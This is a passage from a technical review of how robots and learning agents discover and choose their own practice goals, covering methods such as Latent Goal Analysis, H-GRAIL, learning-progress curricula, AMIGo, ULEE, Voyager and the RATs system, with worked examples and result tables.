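The methods so far turn outcomes into goals without explaining why one outcome should matter more than another. In *Where do goals come from?*, Rolf and Asada (2014) start with what matters to the agent and try to find the goals in it. They define a goal as a set of world states that an agent in a certain situation desires to achieve through its own action. The states in the set may differ in any respect that is irrelevant to the goal.

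This definition rules out "get more reward", because the agent never finishes. It also rules out a sunny day, which is only a wish, because no action can bring it about. By the same reasoning, "ball at the left edge" is a wish. On their account, an affordance is anything the agent could do, and a goal is something it also wants to do. Since statistics about camera pictures can't reveal what an agent wants, they argue that goals must come from some form of reward, which may be intrinsic.

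Their method, Latent Goal Analysis, rewrites a reward function in terms of goals. Let c be the context, meaning what the agent perceives before it acts, and let a be its action:

r(c, a) = −‖h(c) − f(a)‖² + e_c(c) + e_a(a)

The "goal-detection" function h maps the context to a target, and the "self-detection" function f maps the action to its predicted effect in the same space. The first term is largest when the target and the predicted effect coincide. For an arm reaching for a block, h(c) would be the position of the block and f(a) the position of the hand. The other two terms account for any reward that depends only on the context or only on the action, such as the effort of a movement.

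The agent must learn all of these functions from rewards. In the basic version, it first fits a general formula for the reward, including a term for every pairing of a context feature with an action feature. It then uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, to find the few combinations of features that account for most of the interaction between context and action. These combinations become the axes of the shared space. Finally, it places goals and effects in that space to make the leftover terms as small as possible.

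Rolf and Asada prove that this can be done, to any accuracy, for every continuous reward function. Expanding the square shows why:

−‖h − f‖² = 2h·f − ‖h‖² − ‖f‖²

With enough dimensions, the product 2h·f can reproduce any interaction between context and action, and the leftover terms can cancel the other two terms. If every reward function contains "goals" in this sense, finding them is weak evidence that the agent is pursuing anything specific. The evidence is stronger when two or three dimensions are enough and the leftover terms are small.

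They tested the method on 1.6 million visits to Yahoo's front page. The context was 116 facts about a visitor, the action was a choice among up to 49 news items, and the reward was a click. With five dimensions, the method's choices would have earned over 2.25 times as many clicks as random ones, while a standard method needed eight dimensions to pass 2.15. Choosing by the leftover term for the news items alone, which measures how popular each one is, would have earned 2.06 times as many clicks as random choices, so matching items to visitors added only about a tenth.

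The other experiment bears more directly on where an agent's own goals come from. A simulated arm with three joints got more reward the more visually interesting content it fit into its field of view. The hand and an object both counted as interesting, so the reward was highest when they were close together. The context had six numbers: the object's position, the hand's previous position, and two that were pure noise.

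The arm learned to use the object's position as its goal, with an error of about 0.05 on a scale where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no relation. It also learned to predict its hand position from its joint angles, with an error of about 0.2. It used these two abilities to train itself to reach, and by the end its hand touched the object in every test.

The designers did not program reaching as a task, although a reward that peaks when the hand meets the object comes close to doing so. The experiment's main contribution is that it turned a drive into a goal, with a target and a way to compare the result with it. The designers still gave the arm the coordinates of the hand and the object, so it had to discover which of these six numbers mattered but did not have to discover that objects exist.

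### GRAIL

In *GRAIL*, Santucci, Baldassarre and Mirolli (2016) used a much simpler rule for deciding what might matter. If something in the scene changes, the robot treats the result as a possible goal. Their robot, a simulated iCub humanoid about the size of a small child, practised reaching in three dimensions. It detects a change, stores a representation of the result, selects a stored goal to practise, and assigns a policy to it. It then checks whether the goal has come about and, if so, generates its own learning signal.

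*Autonomous Reinforcement Learning of Multiple Interrelated Tasks* (2019) describes experiments in which the goals were to light up spheres. GRAIL trains a separate policy, or "expert", for each goal instead of one policy conditioned on the goal. Learning one goal therefore can't damage what the robot knows about another, but the robot also can't reuse what it learned for one goal on another. A later version in *Autonomous learning of multiple, context-dependent tasks* (2020) adds another policy when a known goal appears in a new context.

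The successor, H-GRAIL, runs on a real industrial arm. In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) placed the arm at a table with buttons, boxes and a red cylinder. H-GRAIL started with an empty list of goals. A button lights up when the arm presses it. The cylinder disappears from view when the gripper closes around it and reappears when the arm lets go. The robot stores an image of each change and later compares it with what the camera shows to determine whether or not it has achieved a goal.

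As a robot becomes more skilled, it goes straight to the goals it knows and discovers fewer outcomes by accident. H-GRAIL therefore has the robot choose between practising known goals and looking for new ones. When it looks for new ones, it first sets up a situation that has led to discoveries before. This matters for goals with preconditions, because a robot has to be holding the cylinder before it can find out that the cylinder fits in a box. The robot also learns which sequences of smaller goals lead to a bigger one.

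Romero and colleagues ran the experiment ten times, with 1,500 rounds of practice in each run. Halfway through, they removed a button and added a second place to put the cylinder. H-GRAIL discovered the two goals involving boxes much earlier than a version that found goals only by accident, and earlier than one that looked for new goals without choosing where to start. It also adapted better to the change.

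This is good evidence that a robot can build its own list of goals, on a small scale. The robot had six possible goals to find: pressing each of three buttons, grabbing a cylinder, and putting it in either of two boxes. Nothing on the table seems to have moved unless the robot moved it. If a ball were rolling on the table, the same rule would keep storing new goals for places where the ball had been, and the robot would have to rely on its method of choosing goals to avoid pursuing them.

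Visible change is only one possible signal that a state is worth storing as a goal. *REAL-X* (Cartoni, Montella and colleagues, 2020) lists others that researchers have used, including how striking a state looks and how rarely the agent has seen it. Each signal misses some possible goals. For example, if the buttons in H-GRAIL's experiment had lacked lamps, the robot might have had nothing to store when it pressed one.

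### What the description leaves out

An agent can't aim at a difference that its goal descriptions don't register, and practice won't help unless it also changes the descriptions.

A learned code can fail in the opposite way, by including too much. Suppose the arm's image code has two numbers, one for how far the drawer is open and one for where the ball is, both from 0 to 1. The goal picture shows the drawer fully open and the ball at 0.2, so its code is (1, 0.2).

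| What the arm did | Code of the result | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---:|
| Opened the drawer fully, while the ball rolled to 0.9 | (1, 0.9) | 0.7 |
| Opened the drawer halfway, while the ball stayed at 0.2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |

Under this test, the arm gets a higher reward for the worse attempt, which leaves the drawer half shut, because of what happened to the ball.

This is likely because the networks that produce such codes are usually trained to reconstruct images, and every wrong pixel adds to the error. If the ball covers 60 pixels and the button's lamp covers 4, with similar contrast, misplacing the ball adds far more error than missing the lamp. When the code is short, the network may therefore keep the ball and drop the lamp, even though the lamp is the only one of the two that the arm can control.

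Researchers have tried training representations that keep only what the agent can influence, or giving the agent a separate description of each object, as in IMAGINE. Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that agents that learn their own visual goals still can't form any other kind.

A deeper difficulty is that what a good description should include depends on the goal, as Amir and colleagues argue. A person can change what they pay attention to when their goal changes, but an arm with a fixed code can't. The goal of opening the drawer would be a good reason to represent the drawer, but the arm can't set that goal unless its code already represents it.

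Cartoni and colleagues describe a similar circular problem in robots that start with only camera pixels, joint angles and touch. Such a robot needs to handle objects to find out what they are, but needs some idea of what they are before it can handle them. The robotics competition they discuss has an easier level that avoids much of this problem by giving the robot the objects' positions.

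## Choosing which goal to practise next

By now the robot arm has a long list of goals and a policy that can attempt any of them, but it can practise only one at a time. It has mastered some goals, can't yet achieve others, and will never control a few, such as "ball at the left edge". If it picks goals at random, it may learn nothing from most of its practice.

In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built a text-only world called Little-Zoo, where each goal combines an instruction, such as "grow lion", with the objects in the scene, which determine whether the instruction is possible. Of the goals they used for training, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping something, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore, and 0.1% growing a carnivore. An agent that picks goals uniformly at random wastes four in five attempts on impossible goals and practises the hardest skill,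 growing a carnivore, once in a thousand attempts. It also keeps spending 16% of its attempts on grasping long after it has learned how.

### Scoring a goal by progress or by difficulty

One remedy is to practise whatever is changing fastest. The learning progress on a goal g is the absolute change in the agent's success rate C:

LP(g) = | C_recent(g) − C_earlier(g) |

Ideally, the agent would choose its next goal g based on how much it would improve by practising g. It can't measure that in advance, so it uses past progress as an estimate.

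Another remedy is to practise goals of intermediate difficulty, using only the recent success rate r:

F(g) = 4r(1 − r)

The score 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a goal, is 1 when the agent succeeds half the time and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. The reasoning is that an agent learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it needs some of each. *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to help a robot choose its practice tasks. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) uses it without the 4, under the name "learnability".

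Suppose the arm has four goals, one of which is to predict which way the ball will roll next.

| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Intermediate difficulty |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Press the button | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Open the drawer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Stack three blocks | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Predict the ball's next roll | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

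Learning progress is clearly highest for the drawer. On intermediate difficulty, the drawer and the ball share the highest score, so the arm would spend as much time guessing at the ball as opening the drawer. Like the entropy reward that Baldassarre and colleagues tested, the intermediate-difficulty formula doesn't distinguish a half-learned skill from pure chance.

Agents rarely just take the goal with the top score, because a goal they never try can never show progress. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, give the rule used by CURIOUS, the program that Manoury and colleagues compared with their wheeled robot. CURIOUS applies it to groups of goals, but it works the same way for single goals:

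p(g) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × LP(g) / (sum of LP over all N goals)

With ε = 0.2, the arm would choose the drawer 78% of the time, the button and the stack 9% each, and the ball 5%.

Intermediate difficulty can also mislead when one success rate covers several different situations. Suppose the goal is "red block in the drawer", and the drawer is open half the time. If the arm always succeeds when the drawer is open and always fails when it is shut, its average success rate is 0.5. The goal then gets the highest possible score for intermediate difficulty, though neither situation is of intermediate difficulty for the arm. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes this problem in training language models on reasoning questions. It proposes predicting how much the results will vary over several attempts at the same question. This variation is zero if the model always gets the question right or always gets it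 wrong.

The score also measures neither novelty nor diversity, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out, so an arm could spend all its time practising slightly different ways of half-opening the drawer.

### Doing well and getting better

Both scores are attempts to formalise the psychological idea that people are motivated by a need to feel competent. Lintunen and colleagues argue that self-determination theory, the main psychological theory of this need, does not distinguish between four things: seeing one's actions have effects, using a skill, doing well at a task, and becoming more capable. They match each with formulas from reinforcement learning.

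The formulas can lead to opposite behaviour. An arm rewarded for doing well at its chosen task should keep pressing the button, since it succeeds 98% of the time, while one rewarded for becoming more capable should work on the drawer. Learning progress fits three of the four meanings because it can identify a good opportunity to use a skill, a task at the right level, or a growing ability. This may be why it appeals to both roboticists and psychologists. Some evidence also suggests that people choose activities based on learning progress.

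Lintunen and colleagues ran no experiments, and they say researchers still need to test the formulas on people and machines. Their most useful observation for a robot builder is that the theory assumes an agent can already tell which changes it caused and which of its skills it is using, abilities it needs before it can seek competence.

### A humanoid robot with joysticks

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, tested learning progress on a real humanoid torso with one working arm. Two joysticks stood in front of it. The right one steered a small toy robot, which could push a tennis ball around an arena. The ball's speed controlled a ring of lights, and a sound played when the ball hit the arena's edge. To make the sound, the humanoid had to move the right joystick so that the toy pushed the ball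 to the edge, but nobody gave it this or any other task.

The robot tracked 15 objects (counting its hand, the light and the sound) and described their movements with 310 numbers. Eight of the objects were distractors. Two of these were other toy robots that moved at random, and the six that did not move included a lamp and the robot's own disabled right hand.

Each object had its own goal space, and a goal was a path for that one object to follow. The exploration loop went like this:

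1. The robot notes the current situation, including where the toy and the ball are.
2. It chooses an object. Four times in five, objects with more learning progress are more likely to be chosen, and otherwise the choice is random.
3. It draws a random goal for that object, such as pushing the left joystick to the right.
4. It searches its memory for the movement that came closest to this result in a similar situation.
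5. It usually repeats that movement with small random changes. The changes begin only at the point where the object started to move last time, so the robot doesn't lose its hold on the joystick while trying something new.
6. It records what happened to all 15 objects. An attempt to move the joystick may turn out to be useful later, when the goal is to move the ball.
7. In one attempt in five, it makes no random changes, and it uses these attempts to measure progress. It checks whether the result is closer to the goal than the result it got for the most similar earlier goal, and updates the average for that object.

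Progress here is a reduction in distance from the goal instead of a rise in the success rate, but the idea is the same.

The table shows the median percentage of each object's possible positions, or light or sound levels, that the robot had produced by the end. The percentages are small because the grid of possibilities is very fine.

| Object | Random movements | Only goals for the ball | Random choice of object | Learning progress | Sequence written by the designers |
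|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left joystick | 4.7 | 3.3 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| Right joystick | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11 | 18 | 17 |
| Toy robot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Ball | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Light | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Sound | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 |

The robot that aimed only at the ball did worst with the joysticks and hardly ever moved the ball. The other columns show that practising with other objects first works better, because each object made the next one much easier to find. About 2.9% of random movements touched the left joystick. Practising with the left joystick led the robot to the right joystick 3.3% of the time, and practising with the right joystick moved the toy 23% of the time.

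Choosing objects by learning progress worked about as well as following the designers' sequence, even though the method wasn't given that order. It worked clearly better than choosing objects at random for the right joystick, the light and the sound, but only very slightly better for the ball.

In a simulated version, run 100 times for each method, an arm could pick up sticks and use them to move toys, while a cat and a dog wandered at random and eight other objects never moved. When the arm chose objects by learning progress, it put one stick in about 62% of its possible positions, compared with 37% when it chose objects at random. The two methods did equally well when Forestier and colleagues removed these distractors, so most of the lead came from ignoring objects the arm couldn't control.

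Step 5's rule for varying movements mattered even more. When the random changes could begin anywhere in the movement, the figure fell from 62% to 13%, since choosing the right goal doesn't help much if the arm then misses the stick.

All these figures measure where objects have been. Moving an object to a requested place is harder, and Forestier and colleagues tested this in a Minecraft world where an agent had to fetch a pickaxe and break through blocks to reach a cart. The typical agent using learning progress met 45% of requests to move the pickaxe and 11% of requests to move the cart, compared with 40% and 9% for one choosing at random. The difference for the cart could easily be chance.

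### Teachers that set harder goals

An agent can train a second network to propose goals instead of scoring a list of them. *Learning with AMIGo* (Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2020) tested an early example, AMIGo, on MiniGrid, a set of small puzzle worlds with rooms, keys and locked doors. A "teacher" network picks a square on the grid, and a "student" has to change what is on it, for example by walking there or opening a door.

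The student earns more the sooner it succeeds. The teacher wants it to succeed slowly:

teacher's reward = +0.7 if the student takes at least t* steps, and −0.3 if it takes fewer or never succeeds

Whenever the student reaches its goal in more than t* steps ten times in a row, t* increases by 1. At first the teacher proposes nearby squares, then squares behind doors, and later squares that the student can reach only by moving obstacles.

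Campero and colleagues ran 114 experiments on six tasks, with five runs of each. A standard learner without intrinsic motivation scored zero on every task. On the three easier tasks, AMIGo scored between 0.83 and 0.93, about the same as random network distillation, the novelty reward from 2018. On the three hard ones, AMIGo scored 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17, while random network distillation scored 0.23, 0 and 0. These averages depend a lot on luck. The 0.17 has a standard deviation of 0.34, which is exactly what one run scoring 0.85 and four scoring zero would give.

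AMIGo also relied partly on a task set by its designers, because both networks earned a reward when the student solved it. A teacher of this kind could also earn rewards for goals that the student did nothing to reach. If it proposed "ball at the left edge", the arm could wait for our ball to get there, and the teacher would earn its 0.7 as long as that took more than t* steps. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extended the method from grid squares to goals stated in words, with the same kind of reward for the teacher.

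Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, changed what counts as difficult. AMIGo and most similar methods judge a goal by how well the agent does straight away. But a goal that an agent fails at first and works out by the tenth try is a good one to practise if the agent will later face unfamiliar tasks. Pappalardo's method, ULEE, lets the agent make a series of attempts, ignores the early ones, and defines difficulty as

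d(g) = 1 − (success rate over the last K attempts)

A search policy explores the world to find states that would make difficult goals. The agent then trains on a goal chosen at random from those with a difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Measuring the difficulty of every candidate would take too many attempts, so a separate network learns to predict it.

Unlike the earlier agents in this section, ULEE's trained policy doesn't take a goal as input. It must use its memory of recent attempts to discover what earns a reward and to improve. Users therefore can't specify a particular outcome, but the policy can start a task that it has no way to represent.

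Pappalardo trained ULEE without outside reward in grid worlds with four or six rooms, then tested it on new goals and rules. Within 20 attempts, it reached more than twice as many goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN, a skill-discovery method introduced by Eysenbach and colleagues in 2018. Its average reward rose up to threefold over 30 attempts. Judging difficulty after adaptation helped more as the tasks got harder. However, in two of the three test sets, ULEE earned no reward on 60% of the tasks.

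Pappalardo also tried describing goals either by the number of each kind of object on the grid or by the exact layout, including the agent's position. The table gives rewards on some standard MiniGrid tasks after 20 attempts, averaged over four runs.

| Task | Random | DIAYN, counts | DIAYN, layouts | ULEE, counts | ULEE, layouts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
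| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Cross a large empty room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Locked room | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With goals described as layouts, ULEE was no better than chance at unlocking a door. The same method for choosing goals worked very well or not at all, depending on how the designer had described the goals. Layouts seem to do better in the empty room, perhaps because they include the agent's position, but the results there vary a lot from run to run.

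Waiting until the agent has adapted doesn't solve the problem of chance either. However many times the arm tries to predict the ball, the difficulty of the task stays at 0.5, which is between 0.1 and 0.9.

### When the success rates mislead

The example with four goals gave the arm exact success rates, but a real arm has to estimate them. Suppose it bases each estimate on 20 attempts. Its true success rate at predicting the ball is always 0.50, but it might get 12 right in one batch and 8 in the next. On average, two such estimates differ by about 0.13. Because learning progress is measured as the absolute difference between estimates, this difference would count as progress, more than half as much as the drawer's real 0.20. With 200 attempts per estimate, the average difference falls to about 0.04, but the arm then spends 400 attempts on one goal it can't improve at.

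A common compromise is to update a running estimate a little at a time, as *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) does for the stages of a robot's task:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest success rate

This filters out noise but reacts slowly. If the arm's real success rate with the drawer jumps from 0.30 to 0.50 and α is 0.1, the estimate reaches only 0.43 after ten updates.

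When there are thousands of goals, even rough estimates take many tries. In Little-Zoo, testing each goal just once would take 25,000 attempts. Gaven and colleagues' method, MAGELLAN, instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success from the wording of the goal and the scene. It estimates learning progress as the difference between the model's current prediction and that of an earlier version. When the agent succeeds at growing one plant, the estimate also rises for similar plants it has never tried to grow. On unfamiliar goals, MAGELLAN's estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that kept a separate record for each goal.

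After 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without help from experts to reach 90% success in every category. A method that used groups of goals written by experts learned faster, mainly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group. An agent that explores by picking groups at random can quickly drop the impossible group, while MAGELLAN explores by picking single goals at random and keeps trying impossible ones. This is a good reason to work out affordances before choosing goals.

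Forgetting causes a different problem, because learning progress here is the absolute change in success. If the arm's success with the drawer fell from 0.50 to 0.30, its learning progress would be 0.20, just as if it had improved. CURIOUS uses the absolute value deliberately, so that the agent returns to skills it is losing. This makes sense if practice restores the skill, but not if the drawer has jammed. It could also trap the arm in a loop if practising stacking overwrites the drawer skill in its network and practising with the drawer overwrites stacking. Both goals would keep showing high learning progress while the arm got no better overall. Keeping the sign of the change would at least let a designer tell forgetting from improvement.

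The arm can stop practising the hardest goals before it has tried them enough to learn them. Stacking three blocks has a learning progress of 0.01, and if the arm had never managed it, the figure would be 0, the same as for an impossible goal. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, note that past progress gives no basis for choosing among goals that have shown none. They add that always practising the goal with the most expected progress would be best if all goals mattered equally, practising one did not affect the agent's success at any other, and practising one did not affect how easily the agent learns later. The joysticks break the last two conditions, since practising with them made the toy and the ball learnable.

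Pappalardo and colleagues ask a language model, once before training starts, which goals are likely to help with which others, and what the agent should be able to do before a given goal is worth attempting. The agent combines these judgements with the learning progress it measures during training. They tested this on 256 goals in the survival game Craftax. When the aim was to achieve one difficult goal, the agent often made substantial progress where choosing goals by learning progress alone had led to little or none. When the aim was to achieve all 256, the gains were modest for an agent limited to basic actions and larger for one that could reuse whole behaviours it had already learned.

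## Letting a language model propose the goals

A language model that can judge which goals are worth practising can also propose goals that nobody has listed. Earlier agents could create new goals only by varying images they had already recorded, as in Skew-Fit, or by recombining words they had already received, as in IMAGINE.

A model trained on a large amount of human writing has much more to draw on. Given a description of the table, it might propose that the robot arm stack the three blocks and then shut the drawer without knocking the tower over. It can also write the achievement test, a program that checks the heights of the blocks and the position of the drawer, so the designers don't have to.

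The model can also judge whether a goal is interesting, which might keep the arm from practising endless ways of half-opening the drawer. *OMNI* (2023) argues that words like "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define, let alone turn into a formula, so it relies on the judgement of a model trained on human writing. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

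### From Minecraft to goals written as code

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) tried this with Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game with no set goal in which players gather materials and make tools. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible. Before each task, GPT-4 also received a description of the agent's belongings and surroundings and a list of completed and failed tasks. It then proposed the next task, such as making a stone shovel, and wrote a program to carry it out. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the program had worked. If it had, Voyager saved the program in a library for reuse. If not, GPT-4 revised the program, moving on to another task after four failed rounds.

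In 160 rounds, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It found 93% fewer when tasks came in random order, and 73% fewer without the second GPT-4 to check for success. The saved programs also helped when Voyager started with nothing in a new world. With them, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three runs, after 19 rounds on average. Without them, it succeeded in two of the three runs and took 36 rounds.

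Some of the proposed tasks were impossible, such as making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. The checker also made mistakes, sometimes failing to count spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Minecraft is probably an easy case, because people have written far more about how to play it than about, say, the contents of a particular kitchen drawer.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to write the simulated environment as well as the goal. For example, if the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, a model writes Python code that builds the bridge, moves the segments, rewards the robot for progress and ends the attempt if it falls off. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. A model then compares the new task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards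 it if it isn't interestingly different. A simulated robot trains on the remaining tasks, and both its successes and its failures are added to the archive to guide the next proposal.

This method could in principle produce any task that a computer can simulate, but Faldor and colleagues limited it to one physics simulator and mainly to a robot with six actions, such as going forward and jumping. They also trained a separate policy for each task. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* instead trains one goal-conditioned agent on reward functions that a language model writes, and picks among them by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, more of its goals were learnable than of those from an adapted version of OMNI-EPIC.

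### How RATs chooses a task

RATs, short for Robotics Agent Teams, applied these ideas to robot arms in June 2026. Zhang and colleagues let it play in a simulator for 50 rounds before giving it any tasks of their own. The language models behind it don't change during play, so everything RATs learns goes into a library of code and a file of lessons from failures.

Each round goes like this:

1. A language model proposes several tasks. Its prompt tells it to play a child of three or four who sees one object, reaches for it and does one simple thing. It also receives the objects in the scene, the robot's skills with their success rates, and the outcomes of recent tasks.
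2. A formula scores the proposals, and RATs picks the one with the highest score.
3. A planner breaks the task into steps, and another model checks the plan against a picture of the scene.
4. A language model writes Python code for the plan, using the robot's built-in functions and any skills it has learned. An automatic check rejects faulty code before the robot runs it.
5. After the attempt, RATs checks whether the whole task succeeded and whether each step did.
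6. If the task failed, a model identifies the first step that went wrong and suggests a correction for the next attempt. RATs can also practise a stubborn step by itself.
7. If the task succeeded, RATs saves the reusable parts of the code as new skills. If it failed, it saves a short lesson.

The score is novelty times learnability:

score = N × 4r(1 − r)

N is the average of 1/√(n + 1) over every object-skill pair in the task, where n is the number of times the robot has tried that pair. The rest is the intermediate-difficulty formula, with r as the average success rate of the skills the task needs. RATs uses a cautious estimate of each rate, the lower end of a Wilson interval, so that one lucky success doesn't make a skill look reliable.

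In one recorded round, a simulated robot faced a tissue box, a cloth, a spray bottle and a cabinet. It had never tried to lift the box, so n was 0 and N was 1. Its skill for grasping and lifting objects from above had worked 5 times out of 12. That is a rate of 0.42, but the lower end of the Wilson interval is only 0.193. The score for lifting the box was therefore

1 × 4 × 0.193 × 0.807 = 0.62

| Proposed task | Novelty N | Estimated success r | Score |
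|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lift the tissue box | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Push the drawer shut | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Pull the drawer further open | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Put the cloth in the drawer | 1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |

RATs also considered picking up the cloth, but ruled it out because the simulator setup didn't support it.

The 0.90 for pulling the drawer open looks far too high. RATs based it partly on a preset success rate for opening the gripper, which is much easier than opening a drawer. In later tests, the robot succeeded at only 20% of its opening tasks. With r at 0.20, pulling the drawer would have scored 0.64, narrowly above the tissue box. The formula's scores are therefore reliable only if RATs correctly matches each task to the skills it needs.

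Novelty did not affect this choice because every proposal got the maximum novelty score. Six of the robot's previous ten tasks had been to lift something, including a sandal, a toothpaste tube and a clothes iron, but lifting a box still counted as completely new because the robot had never lifted that box. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models that write their own practice questions, which can look different but require the same reasoning skills.

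The robot then failed four times to lift the box because its grasp was off-centre, so RATs wrote a new function for centring a grasp. Each new function starts as an experimental skill. RATs promotes a skill after at least three uses if it works at least half the time, and hides it after ten if it works no more than a fifth of the time.

After the 50 rounds, the robot had 27 learned skills and 121 lessons. Some skills came from failures. After the robot failed to open a side-table drawer in the second round, RATs wrote one function to work out which way to pull and another to choose a suitable grasp. The robot later used both to open a cabinet in the tests.

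In a ten-round sample, proposing tasks used only 1.9% of the tokens (the units of text that language models process), while writing code and diagnosing failures used 69%.

### How much the robot gained from play

Zhang and colleagues tested RATs on two sets of simulated tasks, with ten trials per task. On the 60 tasks of LIBERO-PRO, RATs succeeded 43.8% of the time, compared with 23.2% for CaP-Agent0, a single language-model agent that writes robot code using only the built-in functions. On 40 household tasks from MolmoSpaces, the success rates were 38.0% for RATs and 21.0% for CaP-Agent0.

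These figures overstate the benefit of play, because RATs also plans, checks and retries more carefully than CaP-Agent0 during the tests. A further experiment on LIBERO-PRO separated the effect of play from the effect of this extra care. In random play, the robot practised 50 randomly drawn tasks, and in curious play it used the task proposer and the score.

| System used in the tests | No play | Random play | Curious play |
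|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CaP-Agent0 | 23.2% | 24.7% | 32.3% |
| RATs | 36.3% | 38.3% | 44.3% |

The RATs row comes from runs with five trials per task, so its last figure differs slightly from 43.8%. Better execution alone adds 13 points, and curious play adds another 8. On MolmoSpaces, play adds about 5 points with either system.

Random play hardly helped, so the choice of tasks seems to matter. But the advantage of curious play over random play was very uneven. With CaP-Agent0, curious play did better by 31 and 19 points on the two groups of tasks that test different objects. It made little difference on the two groups that test different goals, and it did slightly worse on the two that test spatial relations. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the language model's suggestions from that of the scoring formula, because random play used neither.

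Play seems to be a better use of computing than extra attempts at test time. The 50 rounds of play took about 30 million tokens. When Zhang and colleagues let CaP-Agent0 use an equivalent amount on more attempts at each test task, it reached 26.0%, compared with 32.3% with the skills from play.

The skills also transferred to RoboSuite, a simulator the robot had never played in, where they raised CaP-Agent0's average success rate from 40.3% to 49.1%. Successful two-arm lifts rose from 5 to 17 out of 50 trials, even though the robot had practised with only one arm. Successful handovers from one arm to the other fell from 12 to 10 out of 50.

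Two trials are too few to show that the skills did any harm. The results on MolmoSpaces are more worrying. After play, success at picking up objects fell from 23% to 14% with CaP-Agent0, and from 45% to 37% with RATs. Either drop could be due to chance, but success fell in both cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a learned skill can hurt performance when the agent applies it to an unsuitable task.

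### The trials on a real robot

Zhang and colleagues then gave the skills from LIBERO-PRO to CaP-Agent0 on a real arm, without any real-world practice. With the skills, the arm picked up a cube in 17 of 40 trials, compared with 14 without them, and put a cube in a bowl in 14 of 40, compared with 10.

Chance could easily explain this difference. If the skills had no effect and the 55 successes fell at random among the 160 trials, the trials with the skills would contain 27.5 successes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. They would contain 31 or more about 16% of the time. The two sets of trials would differ by at least seven successes, in either direction, about 32% of the time.

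The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 23. If the true gain is 9 points, an experiment would need about 460 trials with the skills and 460 without to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A second experiment gives better evidence that skills from simulated play can help a real robot. With skills from play in MolmoSpaces, the real arm swapped two cubes in 7 of 30 trials and closed a drawer in 8 of 30. Without them, it never swapped the cubes and closed the drawer twice. If the skills had no effect, a gap as large as 15 total successes to 2 would occur only about once in a thousand experiments. This estimate assumes that the trials are independent, which may not be quite true because they share a robot and a table. The evidence is still fairly good, but even with the skills the arm failed in 45 of the 60 trials.

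### Problems that a program can check

Language models can also set problems for their own training. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model write short programs and then solve puzzles about them, such as predicting a program's output. Python runs each program to find the right answer. The model gets no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus its success rate, so the hardest puzzles it can still solve bring the highest reward. Starting from one program that simply returned its input, a small coding model raised its average score on six mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1% without any human-written problems. But the method accepts only programs that give the same output every time, because those are easy to check. In *DéjàQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite school mathematics problems and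 keep the ones it solved some of the time. Its accuracy on a harder set of such problems rose from 77.4% to 83.7%. However, about 44% of the rewritten problems were invalid before training, and after training the problems that looked most useful were the most likely to be invalid. Using the model's own most common answer as the answer key is even riskier. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a system for 15 rounds, and accuracy peaked in the fourth and then declined. A model learns most reliably from the problems it invents when a program can check the answers.

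It is important for a robot to screen tasks before practising them. *Survive or Collapse*, a 2026 study of models that train on their own programming puzzles, found that a strict filter on which puzzles entered training kept learning stable with every reward tested, and that none of those rewards kept it stable without the filter.

RATs has a similar filter in LIBERO-PRO. Before the robot attempts a goal, the filter checks that the proposed scene loads properly and that the simulator can evaluate the goal. Afterwards, the simulator can check whether the butter is on the plate. A real kitchen has no such built-in check, so a robot there would have to rely more on a model's judgement of camera images. Zhang and colleagues already list heavy reliance on such judgements as a limitation.

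### Whether borrowed goals count

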